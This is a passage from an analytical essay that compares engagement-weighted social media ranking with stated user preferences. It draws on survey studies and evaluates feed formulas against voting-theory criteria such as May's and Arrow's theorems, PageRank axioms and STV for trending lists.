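Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in a chronological timeline, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. The overall advantage was small for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement for every tweet. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. If time spent and stated preferences measured the same thing, users should also have clearly preferred the algorithm's tweets.

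Readers reported that the algorithm's tweets made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The algorithm seems to have picked tweets that provoked stronger reactions of most kinds. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company wants its customers to come back in a good mood.

The study took snapshots during a single two-week period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They also had to judge tweets they might otherwise have scrolled past in a second. The algorithm influenced the chronological set too, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. None of these limitations makes it likely that users secretly thought highly of the political tweets.

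### A feed made from the answers

Milli and colleagues also tested an obvious remedy, ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. For each person, they scored the roughly twenty tweets that person had rated, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This stated-preference timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, and more happiness.

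Hostility fell mostly because the new timeline contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either side also didn't differ significantly from their feelings after seeing the algorithm's picks. Many people who say they don't want hostile politics apparently mean they don't want hostility aimed at their own side.

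The evidence is mixed on whether people's considered choices are less prejudiced than their impulsive ones. *Automating Automaticity* (2023), by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan, provides the best evidence that they are. It argues that fast, automatic choices carry more bias, so an algorithm that learns from them will learn the bias too. According to Milli and colleagues, the study found that ranking by engagement on Facebook showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preferences did. For political groups on Twitter, the pattern was reversed. One explanation is that many people are uncomfortable with favouring their own race when they stop to think about it, but comfortable with favouring their own party.

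The pool was small, at twenty tweets, and the algorithm had already chosen about half of them. Readers might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. When the researchers broke ties by ranking tweets hostile to the other side lower, the timeline became much less hostile without tilting further towards the reader's own side. But that version no longer reflects only what users asked for, because the researchers added the preference for civility.

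### Which clicks fit people's values

Treating all engagement as one thing may be part of the problem. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. Participants described their own values using a standard list of 19, including caring, tradition and societal security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of values using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

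People's values matched the posts of the accounts they followed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that X's algorithm tended to promote from among those same posts, the correlation was −0.15. Whom people follow thus partly reflects what they care about, but the ranking doesn't preserve that match. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

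People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values. The correlations were 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans for reposts, and 0.25 and 0.22 for likes. Replies had almost no correlation with fit to people's values (−0.07 and 0.06), which makes sense if people often reply in order to argue. But Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies the most weight of the three, and far more than likes, even though they were the least related to what people value.

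Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users reply to posts they object to, which trains the algorithm to show more such posts. They say they haven't tested this causally. The engagement data are also thin, with 961 actions by 149 people, and only a small fraction of those actions were replies. A mismatch with someone's general values also doesn't prove that the person didn't want the post, since a user who cares deeply about nature may open the app for football.

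### Feeds that young adults built themselves

People can also show what they want by making a feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to do this. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as usual. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave many more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they showed no such preference in their reactions.

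In the interview, participants picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with an "engagement-maximizing feed", which sorted the 15 posts by how much engagement the originals had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled it less than randomly ordered feeds did.

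Taken at face value, the result is surprising because sorting by engagement matched what people want less well than shuffling did. If engagement were only a noisy measure of what people want, sorting by it should still have done somewhat better than chance.

The design explains some of this. The researchers dropped four people who showed no gap between their coins and their reactions, because they were studying how people understand the gap, not how common it is. They also deliberately included contrasts in the set, such as fact-checks and conspiracy theories, so anyone who sorted by quality was likely to produce a list very different from one sorted by popularity. And the engagement feed was based on what a mass of Facebook users had done, whereas a real platform would have made predictions about the participant or the fictional user.

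Four participants were exceptions and produced feeds much like the one sorted by engagement. Two did so on purpose, approaching the task as a social media company would. One of them explained that a company wants to keep people on its site for as long as it can. The other two wanted something educational and trustworthy, but reflection didn't help them because they didn't know which sources were reliable, and they ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts. The requirement that people know their options applies to considered choices as well as to clicks.

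These feeds also differed from the stated-preference timeline on Twitter in their political mix. Participants tried to include both sides, and their feeds were about as mixed as the one sorted by engagement. The two studies used different samples, but they also asked different questions. Milli and colleagues asked people, as consumers, what they wanted to be shown, while Kim and colleagues asked participants to decide what somebody else ought to see. Like Buchanan's voter with the bootlegger, people may sincerely give one answer for themselves and another when choosing for others. Participants may also have wanted to impress the interviewer. The researchers used fictional users partly to reduce that temptation, but are unlikely to have removed it.

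### What platforms learned by asking

Platforms have known for years that engagement can be a misleading sign of what people want. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) quotes the remark in its account of a day-long workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual posts.

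Platforms can add survey answers to the formula for engagement-weighted ranking. The platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any post. It then gives the predicted answer a weight and adds it to the score alongside the predicted likes and replies. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), the Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray says that this is the same technology as predicting a click, applied to a different outcome.

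A survey can pick up things that a click can't, such as whether someone who liked a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony cares about the singer, the ceremony or the dress. Because the platform chooses at random which users to ask, the answers don't come mainly from the small group who do most of the clicking.

Platforms have so few answers from users that they must predict the rest. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with what users said, which means they accounted for about 4 percent (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers. So even a company that wants to rank by stated preferences will have only a weak guess at them for most posts and most people. Predictions also worked better for some subjects than for others, so an answer about cats may be easier to predict than one about politics.

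Some of the workshop's best evidence comes from usage data rather than surveys. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed without many of its usual penalties for low-quality posts, mainly those for clickbait and for pages full of ads. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube saw the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but had recovered and was rising after three months.

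In both cases people's behaviour over a few weeks suggested the opposite preference from their behaviour over a longer period. Even someone who ignores surveys and relies only on revealed preferences has to decide which behaviour shows what people want. The company has a reason to choose the longer period, but it is a business reason, since the company profits from users who stay.

Nobody has shown that adding survey responses to a ranking makes people much more satisfied. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking rarely affect general measures such as satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

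### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement can reasonably reply that people keep coming back. In *Ranking by Engagement*, the economist Tom Cunningham notes that users whose feeds rank by engagement consistently have much higher long-run retention than users with chronological feeds. The workshop paper reports that when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by about 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over the next three months. It also reports that Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Stray, who is skeptical of engagement ranking, grants that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it.

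The model of the two selves partly supports this reply. The impulsive self can prolong a visit, but the reflective self decides whether to make one, so a person who keeps returning must expect some benefit. However, the user in the fourth row of the first table views ten posts per visit and gets nothing from them overall, yet has no reason to quit. Returning shows that the feed is no worse than the user's other options, but not that it is the feed they would have chosen. Those other options may be poor if all their friends are on the same platform.

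The experiments also overstate the merits of ranking by engagement, because they compared chronological feeds with the platforms' full ranking systems, which include penalties for clickbait and many other adjustments. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experimental feed that curbed the most extreme users without spoiling people's enjoyment.

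Another defence of engagement ranking is that surveys are unreliable. People can tell a researcher that they want balanced, accurate news without then having to read it. The coins in Kim and colleagues' study forced people to make trade-offs, but only with pretend money. People also mostly don't act on their stated wishes when they can. According to Stray, only 1 or 2 percent of users use the controls that would change their feeds. That figure is weaker evidence against the surveys than it seems, because platforms often hide the controls in menus. When Facebook and Instagram put a small X on each post to dismiss it, people used it considerably more than the menu controls, and they dismissed the kinds of posts they said in surveys that they didn't want.

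The reflective self may also be wrong about the person, or at least too strict. Someone who tells a survey that they want more science and fewer memes, and then laughs at memes, hasn't necessarily failed. One of Kim and colleagues' participants regarded social media as a place for fun rather than news. Kleinberg and colleagues can call the impulsive self an obstacle because they leave it out of their definition of benefit, but no experiment could establish that definition. The click and the survey answer are both things the person did, one quickly and one slowly, though the survey answer has the advantage that the person knew someone was asking what they wanted.

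### Choosing, preferring and being better off

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, doubt that the data behind recommender systems are evidence of the relevant preferences at all. The usual justification for these systems is that they estimate what users prefer and recommend items accordingly, so that users get what they prefer and are better off as a result. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories which behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined.

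A misleading headline may lead Ana to choose a post she doesn't prefer. She may also prefer a post but be worse off for reading it, because she follows its bad medical advice. Better data on clicks would solve neither problem. Surveys can help with the first, since Ana can say afterwards that the post disappointed her, but not with the second if she never finds out that the advice was bad.

This is a serious objection to the claim that feeds are good for people, but a weaker one to the claim that they are democratic. Elections count the votes of people who choose badly, and few democrats would discard a ballot because the voter will come to regret it. So a defender of engagement ranking could give up the claim that feeds are good for people and argue that clicks deserve to count simply because people made them.

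A ballot has authority because the voter knowingly uses it to support a candidate. Someone who replies to a post to call it a lie also acts deliberately, but on X that reply can still help similar posts rise in the feed.

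## How does engagement ranking fare against the criteria for voting rules?

Social choice theory offers a way to check the counting itself. Suppose a platform shows everyone the same list, as Slashdot does with its comments. The posts are then the candidates, the users are the voters, and everything a user does to the posts makes up that user's ballot. Post $i$ gets the total

$$S(i) = \sum_{u}\sum_{a} w_a \, n_{u,a}(i)$$

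where $n_{u,a}(i)$ is the number of times user $u$ took action $a$ on the post and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. X's feed uses forecasts instead of counts and works out a separate total for each reader, which changes some of the results below but not the main ones.

Pacuit (2012), in *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, gives one-line versions of most of the criteria in this table.

| Criterion | What it requires |
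|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping two voters' ballots leaves the result unchanged |
| Neutrality | The rule treats all options alike, whatever their names or authors |
| Monotonicity | An option never gains because someone comes to like it less |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, the first ranks higher |
| Condorcet criterion | If there is a Condorcet winner (an option that a majority prefers to each other option, taken one at a time), it comes first |
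| Independence of clones | Adding a clone (an option nearly identical to one already on offer) doesn't change how the other options fare |

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are only two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and a slightly stronger form of monotonicity. Under this stronger form, one voter's change of mind is enough to break a tie.

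To prove this, suppose 50 people prefer post A and 50 prefer post B. Swapping the posts' names still leaves a 50–50 split, so by anonymity the result must stay the same, but by neutrality it must be reversed. Only a tie satisfies both. If one of B's supporters then switches to A, the tie breaks in A's favour, and further switches to A can't undo that. So A wins whenever it has more supporters than B.

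May's theorem supports majority rule because each of its conditions is hard to object to, and anyone who wants a different rule for two options has to reject at least one condition. Someone might do so to give more weight to people who care more, since voters in May's theorem can say which option they prefer but not by how much.

### Five users and two posts

The weighted sum satisfies anonymity because the weight $w_a$ depends on the action, not the person. If Ana and Ben swapped everything they had done, the totals would be the same. But this is a weak guarantee, because anonymity rules out extra weight for particular people without limiting how much anyone can put on their ballot. Elections set that limit separately by giving each voter one ballot paper of a fixed size.

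The sum is also neutral, although platforms' adjustments to it may not be. X's discount for further posts by the same author depends on who wrote them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through X's August 2026 code, describes a bonus that also depends on the author. It raises the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when the reader and the author of an original post follow each other. The discount is easy to defend, since few elections would let one candidate appear on the ballot several times. The bonus makes sense if the feed is meant for conversation, but it would be strange in a public vote on which posts are best.

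The more serious failures come from the weights. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. Five users all prefer post A to post B, and all five like A, which scores 5. One of them also replies to B to object to it. B then scores 10 and ranks first even though all five users prefer A, which violates unanimity.

Engagement ranking also violates monotonicity. Suppose B was dull at first and this user scrolled past it, so it scored 0 and ranked last. Its author then added an insult. She liked B less, but she replied to it, and her reply moved it from last place to first.

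The same problem arises with more users. If 100 people all prefer A to B and all click "like" on A, A scores 100, but eleven angry replies to B give it 110. Personalisation doesn't solve the problem either. With a single reader, a voting rule only needs to copy that reader's order. Yet if a reader who prefers A has a 0.6 chance of liking it and a 0.1 chance of replying angrily to B, the formula gives A 0.6 and B 1.0.

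Engagement ranking is monotonic in actions, since more of any positively weighted action always raises a post's score. But the criteria for voting rules concern preferences, and the platform decides how to translate actions into preferences. If it counts an expression of disapproval as support, adding up the actions correctly doesn't justify the result.

How much this matters depends on how often people reply in protest. Among the X users whom Epstein and colleagues studied, likes and reposts tended to match the users' values and only replies didn't, so Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) is too broad when it says that these users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. Replies made up 6.8 percent of the interactions, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. But if all the other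 interactions had been likes, replies at the 2023 weight of 27 likes each would still have contributed about two thirds of the total score (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93 from likes). Replies can therefore decide much of the order, even though they are few and reflect people's values less than likes and reposts do.

### Voting against a post

Negative weights can correct the ranking in this example. In August 2026, X gave a block about −62 times the weight of a like. If the angry user blocks B's author as well as replying, B's score falls from 10 to about −52 and A ranks first again. The Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of Twitter's 2023 formula made a similar argument for the high weight on negative feedback, which is that users can improve their feeds by spending a little time indicating what they don't want.

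The repair works only if angry people take an action that counts against the post, such as blocking its author. Someone who enjoys an argument has no reason to block the other side, since that would end it. On X, where the formula multiplies weights by probabilities, the expected reply adds more to the post's score than the expected block subtracts, unless the reader is at least about one sixth as likely to block the author as to reply (10 divided by 62.4).

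The negative weights also have an odd order. As Social Media Today noted, X penalises a predicted mute far more than a predicted block, although blocking is usually the more hostile act. If a reader who would have muted an author becomes angrier and blocks the author instead, the post gains the equivalent of 55 likes. The negative weights should prevent monotonicity failures, but here they cause another one.

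*A Like Is Worth 0.5* suggests a reason. According to X's code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, because a rare action needs a large weight before its small predicted probability can affect the total. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the weight of −234 for a report doesn't measure how strongly a person who reports a post objects to it, because part of the weight reflects how rarely people report posts.

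### Why Arrow's theorem doesn't settle the matter

With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks three posts A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. So there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever post is ranked first, two of the three people prefer the same other post.

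In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences. It must have no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail. It must also satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's order of A and B to depend only on how each voter orders A and B, not on where they put C.

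This theorem doesn't apply directly to engagement-weighted ranking, although people sometimes cite it to show that every way of combining preferences is arbitrary. Arrow's voters submit rankings, whereas engagement supplies numbers. If every user gave every post a number that reflected how much they wanted it, the platform could add the numbers up. The totals could never put A above B, B above C and C above A. The order of A and B would depend only on the numbers for A and B, a post that everyone rated higher would have a higher total, and nobody would be a dictator.

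To escape Arrow's theorem, the platform has to treat one person's numbers as comparable with another's. Arrow assumed that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021, *Interpreting the Will of the People*). Suppose Ana comments on anything that mildly interests her, while Ben only ever taps "like", even on posts he loves. Ana prefers B and comments on it, Ben prefers A and likes it, and B wins by 10 to 1. If Ben had Ana's habits, A and B would tie at 10 each, even though neither person's preferences had changed. A rule that had to give the same result however people stretched their own scales would run into Arrow's impossibility again. So engagement ranking escapes the theorem only if Ana's comment and Ben's like are on the same scale, which they aren't in this example.

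Two existing voting rules add up numbers in much the same way.

| | Approval voting | Score voting | Engagement-weighted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the voter does | Marks every acceptable option | Gives each option a number, say from 0 to 10 | Likes, replies, shares, watches |
| Who sets the number | The rule, at one point per mark | The voter | The platform, through its weights |
| Most one person can give one option | 1 | 10 | Whatever that person's actions add up to |
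| How to oppose an option | Leave it unmarked | Give it 0 | Mute, block or report, if these have negative weights |
| What no response means | The voter doesn't approve | It depends on the rules | The user may never have seen the post |

A public list ranked by likes alone is close to approval voting, since each account can usually like a post only once. Ranking by likes alone would have given the right result for the five users. B comes first because the platform gives replies extra weight, which it does to learn more from each user.

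According to Encyclopedia.pub, even approval and score voting meet Arrow's independence condition only if voters judge each option on their own absolute scale, without regard to what else is available. People who approve a mediocre post because the others are worse don't meet that requirement. X's model meets the condition when it scores posts, because the code prevents candidate posts from affecting one another's scores. But the model learned from clicks people made while other posts were on the screen, and a headline that gets a click when there is little other news might not get one when there is a lot.

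### The case for counting intensity

Majority rule counts weak and strong preferences equally. Suppose six of ten users mildly prefer post A to everything else and click like on it, while the other four are passionate about post B and write grateful replies. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher weighted engagement score, 40 to 6. The weighted sum may well give the better result here, because the six lose very little and the four gain a lot.

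The best argument for engagement as a measure of preference is that it reflects how much people care. A reply takes more effort than a like, and people rarely spend effort on things that don't matter to them. Surveys can also ask how much someone cares, but exaggerating in a survey takes no extra effort, while exaggerating through engagement takes at least some time. Ranking posts by effort would then let a committed minority prevail over a majority that hardly minds, which can't happen on a ballot where each voter marks one option.

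Passing over a Condorcet winner isn't clearly a fault. The Borda rule, proposed by Condorcet's French contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others, and it can also pass over a Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the argument to these two men and finds good reasons on each side.

Ambuehl and Bernheim tested which side ordinary people take. Their subjects saw how five other people ranked a set of options and then chose for the group. In one part they assigned work tasks, and in another they decided which Swiss political party would receive a contribution on the group's behalf. Few subjects chose as a majority would have. Most behaved as if they added up points for each rank, and they seemed to infer how strongly people felt from each option's position in the rankings. The researchers found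 similar patterns in general samples from the United States and Sweden.

The intuition that intensity should count is therefore common, but the subjects' choices give engagement ranking less support than this suggests. More than 60 percent of them used rules under which lifting an option out of somebody's last place matters more than lifting it from second place to first. They were looking for compromises that nobody would hate. A formula with large weights on replies and shares instead gives most credit to the strongest reactions. It counts a last place only if the person mutes, blocks or reports, so someone who quietly detests a post has no more effect on its score than someone who never noticed it.

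Effort is also an unreliable sign of intensity. A fast typist with a free afternoon gives up less by replying than a nurse on a ten-minute break. The argument also requires knowing whether the feeling is positive or negative, which effort doesn't show. The four grateful replies and the one angry reply took about the same effort, and the formula gives each of them 10.

### Copies, bots and bait

Clones harm a candidate in an ordinary election by splitting the vote. If two nearly identical posts compete in a public list and each user clicks only one, their supporters divide and a less popular post may beat both. But a feed that predicts each post's score separately rewards duplication, because both copies score highly and appear near the top. People therefore gain by repeating their own successful posts or copying someone else's.

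Platforms have to deal with this outside the sum. X's reordering step balances scores against variety, with a setting of 0.65, where 1 would count only the scores. X also keeps only the best-scoring branch of a conversation. Mick found another measure in the December code, still switched off, that would show one copy of an image when ten accounts post it. These are reasonable repairs, but they make a post's place depend on which other posts are in the pool, so the final feed loses the independence that the scores had.

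The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, every voting rule that doesn't involve chance or a dictator will sometimes reward a voter for misrepresenting what they want. Gibbard's version covers any kind of ballot, so using scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid this problem. In score voting, someone who thinks a post deserves 7 out of 10 may help it by giving it a 10. On a public list with the weights used above, a user who likes a post can multiply their support for it by adding a pointless comment. Users have less reason to do this in a personalised feed, because they mostly change their own feed.

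The theorem assumes that the set of voters is fixed and that candidates can't alter the ballots, but neither assumption holds online. Bots add voters, and engagement bait lets a candidate change what voters do without changing their preferences. For example, an author who ends a post with a deliberate mistake may get dozens of corrections from readers who don't like the post any better. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that publishing the weights might help people game them.

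X's labels for reply bait also cover posts that fish for shares and clicks, and Mick reports that no account is exempt from the one for "like if you agree" posts. The code also contains a penalty for posts by strangers, which was switched off in December. A post would lose 70 percent of its score if its reposts exceeded 7 percent of its likes, or if people clicked its links unusually often. X's name for this pattern is "negativity". The penalty addresses the right problem, since it is meant to distinguish hostile from friendly engagement. But if a post had 100 likes and 7 reposts, a repost from one more admirer would cost it most of its score. A rule designed to fix one monotonicity failure would therefore create another.

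### The axioms behind PageRank

May showed exactly which principles a person accepts by choosing majority rule. In *Ranking Systems* (2005), Altman and Tennenholtz did the same for PageRank, treating each link as a vote. Unlike in most elections, every page is both a voter and a candidate, so a page's votes count for more if other important pages vote for it.

In their version, PageRank imagines someone who follows links at random forever and ranks pages by how often that person lands on them. Altman and Tennenholtz proved that this is the only ranking method that satisfies five axioms:

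1. Isomorphism: renaming the pages changes nothing. This covers both anonymity and neutrality, because voters and candidates are the same.
2. Self edge: a page that adds a link to itself moves ahead of any page it had tied with, and the other pages keep their order.
3. Vote by committee: suppose a page links to B and C, and then replaces those links with links to some new pages, each of which links only to B and C. The original pages keep their order.
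4. Collapsing: if two pages have the same outgoing links, and no page links to both of them, merging them doesn't change the order of the others.
5. Proxy: suppose several equally ranked pages link only to one page in the middle, which links to the same number of other pages. Removing the middle page and joining each page on one side directly to a page on the other doesn't change the order of those that remain.

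The axioms describe influence as something that flows along links and divides evenly between them. Vote by committee shows how this differs from counting likes. A page that sends its votes through ten new pages passes on no more influence than before, whereas someone who opens ten new accounts can cast ten more likes. (Google's working version also lets the imaginary reader jump to random pages, which gives new pages a little influence of their own and has rewarded people for building networks of them.)

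Someone can identify the axioms behind a rule without endorsing the rule. Altman and Tennenholtz separate the descriptive task of finding the principles behind an existing rule from the normative task of choosing principles and looking for a rule that fits them. The self-edge axiom shows the distinction clearly, because it rewards a page for voting for itself. The axioms also make Felten's defence of Google more useful, since a critic can now say which principle is wrong instead of disputing whether links are votes.

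The normative task runs into limits similar to Arrow's. *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems* (Altman and Tennenholtz, 2008) shows that no general rule satisfies both transitivity and a version of independence, two attractive requirements. Transitivity requires that a page with stronger supporters rank higher. This version of independence requires that the order of two pages depend only on how their supporters rank against each other.

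Engagement formulas lack even a descriptive justification for their most important numbers, the weights on each type of engagement. Anonymity and neutrality hold whether a reply is worth one like, 10 or 27. None of the criteria determines this ratio, so the platform must choose it on other grounds.

### Trending lists as elections

In *Equality of Voice*, Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues (2019) apply voting theory to lists that everyone sees, such as Twitter's trending topics and a newspaper's most-read stories. They treat each 15-minute period on Twitter as an election with several winners, in which people vote for a hashtag by using it. They argue that existing lists resemble an election in which anyone may vote as often as they like.

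They illustrate the danger with 100 voters, five items and two places on the list. Items 1 and 2 are about one subject, items 3 and 4 about another, and item 5 expresses an extreme view. Items 1 to 5 receive 30, 9, 20, 19 and 22 first choices. If the two items with the most first choices win, the list contains items 1 and 5, even though 78 of the 100 voters put item 5 last. The supporters of items 3 and 4 outnumber those of item 5 by 39 to 22, but they split their votes between the two.

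Chakraborty and colleagues propose the single transferable vote (STV), in which voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota wins, and any surplus votes pass to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those votes also pass to the voters' next choices. With two places and 100 voters, the quota is 34. Item 2 drops out first, and if its 9 votes go to item 1, that item wins with 39. Its surplus of 5 goes, say, to item 4, which now has 24. Item 3 is then last with 20 and drops out, and its votes go to item 4, which wins the second place with 44 while the extreme item stays at 22.

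Users can't be expected to rank a thousand hashtags every 15 minutes, so the researchers predicted their rankings. For Twitter, they inferred the interests of 300,000 users from the experts those users followed, which let them include people who had posted nothing in the period studied. They collected more than 230 million tweets by about 15 million American users from February to July 2017, and ran their elections on the July data. They also used records of 3.1 million readers of Adresseavisen, a Norwegian newspaper. The table gives their approximate results for Twitter. A user counts as satisfied if at least one of their ten favourite hashtags is on the list, and a hashtag counts as disliked if it is in the bottom tenth of the user's ranking.

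| Counting method | Satisfied users | Users who dislike the average winner |
|---|---|---|
| Every use of a hashtag counts | Under 50% | 25% |
| One vote per active user | Under 50% | 5% |
| Twitter's own trends | Under 50% | 5% |
| One predicted vote for every user, active or silent | Over 70% | Almost none |
| STV with predicted rankings for every user | Over 70% | Almost none |

Limiting each active person to one vote reduced the number of disliked winners the most, and adding the silent users helped further. Some of the hashtags that won under the cruder methods, including one that called for the extermination of Syrians, were near the bottom for more than 90 percent of users. STV improved little on a single predicted vote by these two measures, but it did better on demographic balance. Under nearly all the other methods, women were under-represented among users of more than 40 percent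 of the winning hashtags, and men among users of about 15 percent. Under STV, the two figures were almost equal.

STV should also make a list harder to hijack. Most of Twitter's trends had the support of less than 0.001 percent of users, or about 150 people out of 15 million. To guarantee one of ten places under STV, a campaign would need about one eleventh of the voters, or nearly 1.4 million accounts. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the researchers had only a 1 percent sample of tweets and so missed most of each trend's supporters, but the gap would still be very large.

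The satisfaction figures need more caution because nobody asked Twitter users whether they preferred the new lists. The researchers predicted people's rankings, then used those predictions both to choose the winners and to judge how satisfied people were. This gave the methods that relied on the predictions a large advantage. As a check, ten volunteers ranked ten hashtags in each of 15 periods. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.70 with the predictions, against 0.32 for a random order. That baseline is puzzling, since the usual form of the measure averages about zero for random orders.

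Casting votes for Twitter users who stayed silent is also uncomfortable, since they would never have seen the ballots cast in their names. *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (Kahng, 2021) describes a more consensual version from a project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes on donated food. Participants built models of their own views on who should receive donations, either by judging pairs of cases or by writing down rules. After seeing how the models behaved, they picked the one that represented them better, and it was used to vote on their behalf.

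### Does every voting rule fail something?

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that established voting rules have defects too. STV violates monotonicity, because moving a candidate up some ballots can change who is eliminated first and cause that candidate to lose. Under the Borda rule, adding a candidate very similar to an existing one can change the result, and majority rule can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If no rule is perfect, it may seem unfair to hold a feed to standards that elections don't meet.

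This is a good answer for some of the failures. A platform can't be blamed for passing over a Condorcet winner to respect strong feelings, because reasonable people have disagreed about that trade-off for more than two centuries. It also can't be expected to produce a public ranking that strategic users could never exploit, since Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that this would require a dictator or an element of chance.

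The five users, however, had only two posts to compare, and Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply only when there are at least three options. By May's theorem, majority rule is anonymous, neutral and monotonic when there are two options, and it also satisfies unanimity. STV with one winner and the Borda rule both reduce to majority rule in that case, so their defects disappear. The weighted sum still puts the post that everyone prefers in last place. Strong feelings don't justify this ranking either, because the only user who felt strongly about B wanted it gone.

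Ranking by likes alone would avoid this as long as people like only what they want to see, since nobody who prefers A would like B and not A. But it would also discard the grateful replies and much of the platform's information about how strongly people feel. A platform could keep the replies and use a language model to separate thanks from protest, though the model might misread sarcasm, or it could ask a sample of repliers whether they wanted more posts like that one. It could also cap how much one person adds to any post's score. The angry reply would then count no more than a like, and A would beat B by 5 to 1.

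## Are clicks equal and independent votes?

Even with a cap on what one person can add to a single post, Ana could react to a thousand posts while Ben reacts to two. The anonymity criterion doesn't prevent this, because a rule that counts every action equally treats people equally only if they act about equally often, and in practice a small minority takes most of the actions.

### Who posts and who reacts

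The most uneven figures are for posting. The Hill reports that in a Pew Research study from February 2024, the most active 25 percent of adult TikTok users in the United States produced 98 percent of the public videos. The average user in that group therefore posted almost 150 times as many public videos as the average user outside it. According to Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024), 49 percent of users had never received a like.

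Posts are more like candidates than votes, though, and an election can be fair even if few citizens run for office. The comparison with voting depends more on who reacts to posts. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, studied 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left on Naver News, South Korea's largest news platform, between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50 percent of the comments and the least active half wrote 15 percent, so on average a person in the top tenth wrote about 17 times as many as a person in the bottom half. Politics was the most unequal of the six subjects compared, and inequality rose sharply during presidential elections. Readers who never commented aren't counted, so the gap among all readers must be wider.

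Deliberate judgements are just as concentrated. On X, volunteers rate Community Notes, which add context to other people's posts. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that 20 percent of the raters supply roughly 80 percent of the ratings. On Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion boards, *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) finds that comments are concentrated among fewer users in larger communities, although the increase in concentration slows in the very largest. Some Reddit accounts posted around ten million comments a month, or about four a second, so some of the most active accounts are automated.

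The people who act most also hold different views from everyone else. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used a national election survey that asked Americans which platforms they used, how often they posted about politics and how they voted. In 2020, weighting Twitter users by how much they posted gave Democrats a lead of about 45 points. By 2024, the platform's users still leaned slightly Democratic, but the same weighting reversed the result and gave Republicans a modest majority. On both Facebook and X, people with the widest gap between their feelings towards the two parties posted most about politics.

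Törnberg's figures are rough because they rely on people's memory of how often they post and on assumed numbers of posts for answers such as "multiple times per day". They also measure posting rather than liking. Still, Kim and Noh found a similar pattern in recorded behaviour: the heaviest commenters were significantly more likely to write hostile comments.

### How activity becomes influence

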